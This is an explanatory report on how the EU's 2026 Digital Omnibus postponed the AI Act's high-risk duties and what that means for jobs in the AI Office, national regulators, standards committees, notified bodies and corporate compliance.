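# How the EU's Delay of the AI Act Affects Careers in Implementing It

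## What the Digital Omnibus delayed and which jobs depend on it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages over several years. Each stage creates work for officials who enforce the rules, engineers who write technical standards, assessors who check products, and compliance staff who keep companies within the law. On 27 July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the largest block of these duties by 12 to 16 months and rearranged some of the rest. As a result, much of the work expected by people who had taken jobs implementing the Act, or were training for them, will now start later, and some of it will be with a different employer.

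### The staged duties and the people who work on them

The Act's bans on a short list of practices took effect on 2 February 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models) have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. Transparency rules, for instance on marking AI-generated images and text, followed on 2 August 2026.

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and border control. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk. A company that sells a high-risk system must meet requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and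 run a quality management system.

Four groups of people have jobs that depend on implementing the AI Act. The first works at the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second works at the national competent authorities, which each member state names to police the market or approve the bodies that assess products. The third works on standards and assessment. Committees at the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, and if a company follows one, its product is legally presumed to comply. Notified bodies are independent organisations authorised to check certain products before sale. The fourth group, probably the most scattered, is company compliance staff and the lawyers and consultants who advise them.

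These jobs depend on one another. A compliance team can prepare its file far more cheaply once it has a harmonised standard to follow, and an assessment body needs a national authority's approval to become a notified body under the Act. Delays early in this chain caused problems for everyone later in it.

### From "no pause" to a new law

Governments raised the idea of a pause before companies popularized it. *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, reports that Poland suggested a pause at a Council meeting on 5 June 2025 and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. That month, the Commission said it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (3 July 2025).

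That report was prompted by "Stop the Clock", an open letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Executives from Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and dozens of other organisations urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" covering both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models that were due to take effect a month later. They argued that the standards, guidelines and code of practice for general-purpose models were unfinished, and they hoped to use the pause for "further simplification of the new rules". In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), experts, academics and campaign groups opposed any attempt to delay the Act or reopen its text.

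The Commission answered on 4 July. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were set in a legal text. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a reporter pointed out that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026, about when the high-risk duties would begin. Regnier replied that "they will be ready when they will be ready" and mentioned a simplification omnibus coming later in the year. For anyone planning a career around August 2026, those two remarks were a better guide than the denial.

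Less than five months later, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its reasons appear almost unchanged in recital 2 of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Standards and the national arrangements for supervising the Act and assessing products were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

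Both official reasons for the delay concern unfinished implementation work. Moving the deadline did not make it a smaller task to write the standards or set up the authorities. Critics instead say Europe caved in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The critics have more of a case on the law's narrowing of which product components count as high-risk, because late standards explain the postponement reasonably well but do not explain that change.

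Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the new dates early. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. But the talks collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, traced the failure to the products in Annex I. Parliament wanted AI in machinery, medical devices and similar goods to be governed by the laws for each sector instead of directly by the Act, and the Council and the Commission refused. Michael McNamara, who led the file in Parliament, had himself warned that this route could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN-CENELEC, feared that structural changes would undo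 some of the foundations his committees had spent years on.

The 2 August 2026 deadline remained law until a new law changed it, so compliance teams had to prepare for it even though nearly everyone in Brussels expected it to move. The institutions reached a deal on 7 May after nine more hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*), and the Council followed on 29 June. On 30 June, *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026), a note from the law firm DLA Piper, still advised organisations that use AI in employment to keep preparing. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

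### What moved, what stayed and what lawmakers added

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
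| Machine-readable marking, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

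The companies behind the 2025 letter got roughly half of what they wanted on high-risk systems and nothing on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and that warning is plainly right for anyone who works on large language models.

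The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties on companies. Section 4, on notified bodies and the authorities that approve them, has applied since 2 August 2025. Lawmakers did not give member states a new date for setting up their authorities, even though delays in setting them up were one of the two reasons for the postponement.

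The additions also create work. The two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover more than apps built to undress people in photographs. A provider also breaks the law if its system makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. Every company with an image generator now needs someone to judge whether its data cleaning, refusal training and output filters are good enough, and to be ready to defend that judgement. The Commission is also due to write guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law by 1 August 2027, rules to remove overlaps between the two by 2 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027.

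How the delay affects compliance officers depends on which AI systems they are responsible for. An officer responsible for a chatbot has more to do in December 2026 than in July, while one responsible for recruitment software has gained another year to prepare.

### Fixed dates in place of a readiness test

The Commission had originally proposed a conditional start instead of a fixed date. The high-risk duties would apply only after it had formally decided that adequate support, such as standards or guidelines, was available. Annex III duties would start six months after that decision, and Annex I duties twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or not at all, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

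If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 March 2027, Annex III duties would have begun on 1 September 2027 and Annex I duties on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for Annex III duties, because the backstop would have come first.

Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and kept the backstops, so the latest dates the Commission had proposed became the only dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported at the time of Parliament's March vote that members wanted predictability and legal certainty.

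For employment this is mostly an improvement, I think most hiring managers would agree, since a budget request needs a date.

A compliance manager can plan recruitment backwards from December 2027, whereas the trigger would have given as little as six months' notice. However, the start date no longer depends on whether the standards are ready. When the deal was done, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) expressed confidence that the new sequence would help to ensure that standards and other tools were in place before the rules start. Recital 40 of the final law likewise urges the Commission to have them ready "in due time". Neither statement provides for what happens if the standards are late again, so the duties would start without them unless lawmakers amended the Act once more.

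### Four ways a change of law reaches a job

The Digital Omnibus could affect jobs in more ways than the word "delay" suggests. Some of its provisions could postpone work, and others could cancel it, move it to another employer, or assign it without funding.

The new Article 113, third paragraph, point (c), postpones the dates for the high-risk rules, and Article 57(1) gives national authorities until August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes. A consultant who was to make a client's recruitment software comply by August 2026 still has to write the same compliance documentation, but the client can wait to order it. The delay is an annoyance for someone with a permanent post, but someone whose contract runs out in early 2027 might lose the job.

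Lawmakers cancelled fewer requirements than they delayed. They deleted two items from a registration form (points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B) and softened the duty to train staff in AI literacy. New paragraphs in Article 6 also exclude systems from the "safety component" category if they serve only convenience, performance or similar purposes and their failure would not endanger anyone, so some products will not need high-risk documentation.

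The larger cancellation comes from the postponement itself. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, under the old timetable, the maker of a hiring tool that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply before selling it. Now the maker can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without complying, and that compliance work may never be needed. How much work is lost depends on how often companies redesign their systems, which nobody has measured. Frequent software updates should limit the loss if authorities count them as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

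Article 75(1) moves some supervisory work from national authorities to the AI Office, which gets sole charge of many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus also moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This may favour engineers who know machine safety over AI Act generalists.

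The remaining problem is funding for the AI Office. Article 64(3) promises it "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", and recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff under the same reservation. Lawmakers therefore gave the Office its tasks in July 2026 but left funding for the posts to later budget negotiations.

Several of these changes can affect the same person. An inspector who joined a national authority to supervise high-risk AI may find that the hiring tools she was meant to check don't have to comply until December 2027, and that some will stay exempt after that unless their makers change the design. She may also find that the European Commission now supervises the assistant built by a big model developer.

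## Posts in the AI Office and national authorities

The Digital Omnibus gave companies more time to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it also expanded the AI Office's work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the Office has had sole charge of a large class of AI systems since 2 August 2026, on top of the general-purpose models it already supervised. For now, it can hold these systems only to the rules already in force, mainly the bans and the transparency duties. But enforcement teams take a long time to hire, and the Commission needs them in place before the high-risk duties apply.

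### Which systems moved to Brussels

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In the new Article 75(1), the European Parliament and Council made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group. Without the extension, a developer could perhaps have returned to a national regulator just by putting its app in a subsidiary.

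The AI Office is also responsible for AI in very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This applies regardless of whose model the AI runs on. The Commission already supervises these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Lawmakers made exceptions for some systems that developers build on their own models. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise these. The exceptions cover AI related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. They also cover AI for the administration of justice, systems provided by police and border authorities, and systems provided by banks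 and insurers where a financial supervisor is responsible. As drafted, they don't cover AI inside the very large platforms.

The Office's sole charge covers the companies that provide these systems. An outside organisation that merely uses one stays under national supervision.

| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A model developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| A model developer's hiring tool, built on its own model | AI Office |
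| An employer that uses this hiring tool | National authority |
| A start-up's hiring tool, built on another company's model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A model developer's system for running a power grid | National authority |

Two hiring tools could therefore run on the same model, do the same job and have different supervisors. A national inspector investigating an employer may also need evidence about a tool whose maker is supervised only by the AI Office.

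Makers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's control must report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information on to the national authority where the maker is based. National authorities can ask the Office to act against a system, and the Office should tell them within four months whether it will. National authorities must also help with the Office's inspections on their territory. The Commission is also responsible for any outside check a system needs before sale.

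### Fifty-three posts and no new officials

In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts. It expected to fill 15 of them with existing staff: five officials, about five contract agents with legal or procedural expertise, three contract agents for an EU-level regulatory sandbox planned for 2028, and two people to manage IT tools. It could not reassign more people because its staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act.

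The other 38 posts would be new, and all of them would go to external staff, meaning contract agents, seconded national experts and interim workers. The Commission asked for no new officials. It planned to pay the external staff from Digital Europe, an EU funding programme for digital technology, and to take the 2027 money from the programme's AI budget, which would leave less for AI projects.

Staff costs for all 48 external posts, including the ten the Office would redeploy, come to €4.858 million in 2027. That is a cost to the Commission of about €101,000 per post, not a salary. The statement isn't entirely consistent about redeployment, since one of its footnotes describes all 48 posts as additional.

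The Commission made its estimate of 53 posts before lawmakers extended the Office's power to whole corporate groups, so the estimate was based on a slightly different set of duties.

### How many people work there

The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the total at more than 140, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Unless the actual total was well above 140, the Office had gained about 15 staff in nine months, although it had planned to recruit 35 in three.

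Over 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, perhaps because she counts a narrower group. By either count, a few dozen people are responsible for checking the most capable models of every company that sells in the EU.

On 31 July 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026). The number matches the 38 additional posts in the Commission's proposal, probably not by coincidence.

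The same month, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised roughly 40 jobs for 2027. The Commission doesn't appear to have explained publicly how these relate to the 38, but the dates suggest two separate groups of people. Applications for the 2027 jobs closed on 8 September 2026, so nobody hired that way could have joined a team due to start work in August.

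The 38 posts that the Commission announced in July may overlap with the advertised jobs, since both depend on the 2027 budget procedure. The Commission had costed the new staff for only six months of 2026 and had to request their 2027 funding in that procedure. It may have filled only some of the posts and may use the 2027 recruitment to fill the rest.

The Office is therefore adding between about 40 and 80 people. A candidate should probably assume the lower figure until the Commission publishes a new headcount.

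### The July 2026 call as a contract

The Commission divided the 40 openings among four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Most recruits would join the regulation and compliance unit or the AI safety unit. Each contract initially lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years.

Applicants submit a form to a database rather than applying for a particular post, and the Commission searches the database whenever a vacancy comes up. It may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview, but passing doesn't guarantee a job offer.

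The call is subject to the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028–2034. Depending on the outcome, the Commission reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". It can also move posts elsewhere.

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council agreed on the first budget on 11 November 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Budgetary procedure 2027*, 2026), and Parliament adopted it later that month by 406 votes to 184 (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026). The EU will therefore start 2027 with a budget, but this doesn't guarantee 40 jobs, because the Commission still decides how to allocate the posts.

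The long-term budget is the bigger worry. *EU's Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society* (Scott, 2026) reports that EU governments wanted a deal by the end of 2026 so that lawmakers could pass the necessary legislation during 2027. In its draft, the Commission asked for 2,500 additional staff and cited a shortage of experts in fields such as IT security and AI, according to Heise's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. Judging by Euronews' *EU institutions face budget cuts as member states scramble for money* (2026), member states have been pushing for cuts instead.

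An engineer who starts at the AI Office on 1 March 2027 would have a first contract that runs to the end of February 2028. The 2027 budget would pay for ten months of it, and the new long-term budget would have to cover the last two. The Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, so she would have nine months to prepare for high-risk cases and three months to work on them before the contract ends. If the Commission extended her contract as far as it can, she could stay until the end of February 2033. After that, she would need a different kind of post.

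The delay to the high-risk duties hardly threatens her job. She can spend 2027 on general-purpose models, where the Commission already has full powers, and the later start gives her time to learn the work. The bigger risk is the timing of her contract, which comes up for renewal two months into a new budget whose size nobody knew when she applied.

Recital 29 of the final law calls for enough permanent staff, but a recital only explains what lawmakers intended and doesn't oblige anyone to create a post. Lawmakers evidently saw that an investigation of a large AI company could easily outlast a one-year contract, and that the company's lawyers would notice if the people who understood the case kept leaving. So far the Commission hasn't acted on the recital, as neither its estimate nor the July call contains any new permanent posts.

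Short contracts have some advantages for the Commission, which can hire contract agents without running a full competition for officials and can change the mix of skills as the technology changes. The terms may also suit someone in their twenties who wants two or three years inside a regulator. They are much worse for a specialist with a mortgage and a permanent job in another country, who is often the person the Office most needs.

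### Why the posts are hard to fill

The AI Office struggles to compete with AI companies on pay. Its advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Most Europeans would consider that good pay, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave its managers little room to offer more.

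Recruitment is also slow. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that it takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

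Applicants must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. The Commission feels pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule requires this and attributed it to an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that the pool of European AI talent is small, and that many of the best people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

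Looser rules on hiring and pay can help a public body recruit, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and it pays above normal civil service rates. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The comparison somewhat favours the institute, which does research and testing and has no AI Act to enforce. But the gap is harder to defend because the AI Office has legal duties and a smaller staff.

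Outsiders have suggested much larger numbers. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. Even if the 38 and the 40 don't overlap, the whole Office would have only about 220. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and expects the systems it gained from the Omnibus to make this worse.

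These figures are judgements about what good enforcement would require, and nobody can check them against a real caseload yet. But they all indicate that the AI Office has too few staff for its work, so those staff are more likely to lose their jobs through a budget decision than through a lack of work.

### National authorities are late

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess AI systems. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, twelve had named one or had plans under way, and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute's running list. The six were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

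EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. It's not clear who would have enforced it in a country that had not named an authority six weeks earlier.

The twelve countries in the middle group are in very different situations. Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, but it is in this group because the authority that will approve assessment bodies existed only in a draft law. Germany's government adopted a bill in February 2026 that would give both tasks to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy. In June the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament. Until it does, the regulator will struggle to justify permanent posts for tasks it doesn't formally have.

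Ireland, one of the nine, gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies and planned to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate them. Finland also relies on existing authorities, including its medicines and energy regulators, and the Netherlands proposes to use ten. Poland, more unusually, plans a new commission for AI, which the lower house of its parliament approved on 11 June 2026.

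The choice of model affects how many jobs are advertised and how easy they are to find. A new agency has to advertise for a director, lawyers and engineers, and it calls these AI jobs. When a government instead adds the AI Act to the duties of 15 existing bodies, current staff may do much of the work, with perhaps a vacancy or two at each body. A market surveillance officer at a medicines agency may spend half her week on the AI Act without having "AI" in her job title.

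### Fewer national jobs or later ones

The postponement has probably delayed most of the national jobs rather than eliminated them. Governments still have to name their authorities, and the Act requires them to provide adequate staff, money and technical resources, but they are now under less pressure to do so quickly. A finance ministry that faced enforcement of the high-risk rules in August 2026 can now put off much of the spending until the 2027 or even the 2028 budget.

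Some jobs in national authorities may disappear. In its proposal, the Commission weighed the cost of its new posts against savings for member states, which would no longer have to oversee the systems supervised from Brussels. It also argued that the transfer would help countries that struggle to find specialists. Both points are reasonable, and they give governments grounds to hire fewer people. Specialists who hoped to test chatbots and other systems from the big model developers at national level are the most exposed, because the AI Office is now responsible for almost all of that work.

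National authorities have many more cases than the AI Office, though the companies involved are less famous. They supervise every system that a company builds on somebody else's model, unless it is part of a very large platform, as well as systems that use no general-purpose model. They also supervise the employers, banks, hospitals and public bodies that use AI. These organisations far outnumber model developers, and most will never deal with regulators in Brussels.

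At the AI Office, the work has already started, but contracts are short and depend on a budget still under negotiation. A post at an established national regulator may well be more secure, since the regulator has other laws to enforce while it waits, but whoever holds it might see few high-risk cases before 2028. Candidates are in the weakest position in countries that haven't yet decided which authority will do the hiring.

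## Work in standards bodies, assessment bodies and company compliance

Regulators' jobs depend on public budgets, but other jobs on the AI Act depend mostly on when companies need a standard to follow, a certificate or a finished compliance file. The Digital Omnibus moved most of those dates. People who write standards now have more work than before the delay, while company compliance staff have permanently lost some of the work they expected.

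### Who writes the standards and who pays them

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally requested standards in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the AI Act, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final requirements for high-risk systems.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how a draft becomes a harmonised standard. National standards bodies appoint experts, who write the text in working groups. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. Once CEN and CENELEC have finished the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard can rely on the presumption that they comply with the Act only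 after this reference is published.

Few people make a living from standards work alone. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, so a safety engineer at a medical device company might spend a day a week on JTC 21 while her job title and salary stay the same. Large companies can spare such people more easily than start-ups can.

The EU funds some groups that would otherwise struggle to take part in standards work. In an average year, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million, the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. These grants cover standards on every subject, so only part of the money goes to AI. Individual experts can get support from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of the programme's fellows as convenor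 for the Act's quality management standard.

For someone with a policy background, the four grant-funded organisations are probably the most likely employers in this field. They also influence the standards. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission holds no official figures, the membership list doesn't show who employs the experts, and some of the independents may be consultants with industry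 clients. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Experts usually join standards committees through a national standards body. Luxembourg's, for example, offers companies access to both the European and the international AI committees through a national commission (ILNAS, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Confidentiality is one drawback for a career, because experts can't show their drafts to a prospective employer and the code of conduct limits what they can reveal about who else took part.

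The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. For other laws, the Commission can hire outside consultants to check standards before approving them, but it chose to do this work in-house for the AI Act, which is better for AI Office staff than for freelancers.

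### One standard in force and more on order

By October 2025 the drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

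The first standard approved under the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system must run. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Compliance teams can now start building on it, though the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is somewhat exaggerated for a quality management standard. As of July, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were among those still to come.

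Going from approval to legal effect took about four months. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to approve the remaining standards by about the start of August 2027 for them to have legal effect by 2 December, when the Annex III duties begin. Companies would then have no time to apply them. A compliance manager who wants a year to work with a standard needs it by December 2026, which is roughly the target CEN and CENELEC set themselves.

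Companies have good reason to care about these dates. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". International standards can't always replace them. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because it treats risk differently. Experience with ISO/IEC 42001 may still help a job applicant, but following it doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act.

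Late standards helped cause the delay, but lawmakers have called for more standards. Article 40(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the Commission to request them "without undue delay" for companies that must meet both the AI Act and a product-safety law. A maker of AI-based medical devices, for instance, could then follow one set of tests and documents for both laws. Under Recital 21, these joint standards should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already listed in the Official Journal. The committees therefore can't do much of the work on joint standards until they have finished the standards already under way.

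This makes standards work steadier than it looked in 2025, and demand is likely to last beyond the December 2027 deadline, but it may not create many new jobs. The law creates a request for standards but doesn't fund salaries for the people who write them, and the experts best able to do the work are often already trying to finish the late drafts. Companies may well prefer to give an experienced engineer more committee time than to hire a newcomer. Candidates who know both AI and a regulated product are probably best placed, since the joint standards require knowledge of both.

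In October 2026 the Commission also proposed reforms to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Lawmakers still have to adopt them, so they may come too late for the first AI standards.

### Assessors get an easier application and a deadline

Most Annex III systems don't need an outside assessor. A company that makes a hiring or credit-scoring tool, for example, checks its own compliance. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the only Annex III group for which the Act provides for assessment by notified bodies. Assessors have a larger market in Annex I products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, so their workload depends mainly on the August 2028 date.

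The Omnibus makes it easier for existing assessment bodies to enter this market. A body that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law has such a procedure. It needs only one AI Act designation even if it works under several product laws, and it can reuse its existing certificates. These changes are less help to a new firm that wants to assess only biometric systems, because it has no product-law approval to combine with its application.

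Bodies approved under product laws can also temporarily assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. They must already have shown that they are independent and have competent staff, including people who understand AI. The original Act set no end date for this power, but the amended Article 43(3) requires these bodies to apply for designation within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force, by late January 2028.

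The period ends about six months before the duties for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028. Recital 18 describes the power itself as lasting 18 months, whereas the article sets only a deadline for applying. On the recital's wording, a body whose application was still pending in August 2028 might be unable to assess AI just when manufacturers needed it to. The article is the binding text, but a cautious body would apply well before the deadline. It would then have to recruit or train AI assessors during 2027, before mandatory assessments brought in much income.

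A new annex shows what expertise assessment bodies will need. Each body must state which products and types of AI it can assess, using codes for 11 product laws, three kinds of biometric system and eight kinds of AI technology. For example, to assess a medical device that reads X-rays, a body would need the code for medical devices and the code for AI that processes images and video. Someone who knows both medical devices and this type of AI is likely to be more useful to the body than someone who knows only the Act.

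The list has no code for machinery because the AI requirements for machines will move to the Machinery Regulation. Assessors who already check machines under that law will probably do most of this work, although their employers may need AI specialists to help them. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, so the standards experts' work remains useful for machinery.

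Late standards could increase demand for assessors. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use this option only when standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all of the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 doesn't cover them because it deals with quality management. If the other standards are late again, more manufacturers will have to pay a notified body for the check.

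For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission must delegate any outside check to a notified body, and the provider pays. This part of the Office's new role therefore creates jobs at testing companies instead of in Brussels.

### Which company work will come back

For company staff and their advisers, the date a system first goes on sale matters more than the length of the delay. One example is a hiring tool sold to private employers.

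| First sold in the EU | When the maker had to comply before the Omnibus | When it has to comply now |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | After a significant design change from 2 August 2026 | After a significant design change from 2 December 2027 |
| From 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027 | Before selling it | After a significant design change from 2 December 2027 |
| From 2 December 2027 | Before selling it | Before selling it |

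Work on tools from the middle period is the most likely to disappear. Recital 39 confirms that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A maker therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and leave the design unchanged. This creates some work for its lawyers, because someone has to judge which updates count as significant and keep a record of the original design.

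At companies that plan to launch new high-risk systems after the deadline, the work is mostly postponed.

Small clients may buy less advice even after the deadline. The original Act let only the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system, and the Omnibus extends this to other small and medium-sized companies that aren't tied to a larger group. The Commission must also provide a shorter form for technical documentation, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire for assessing effects on fundamental rights. These changes are sensible, but consultants who charge by the day will lose some work as clients use the free forms instead.

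In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the changes could save businesses, public authorities and others between €297 million and €433 million. Some of that money would have been income for advisers. Lawmakers kept two duties that the proposal would have abolished, so the final saving is probably smaller.

The first was AI literacy. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI have had to take measures to ensure that their staff know enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Under the final law, companies must still "take measures to support" it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

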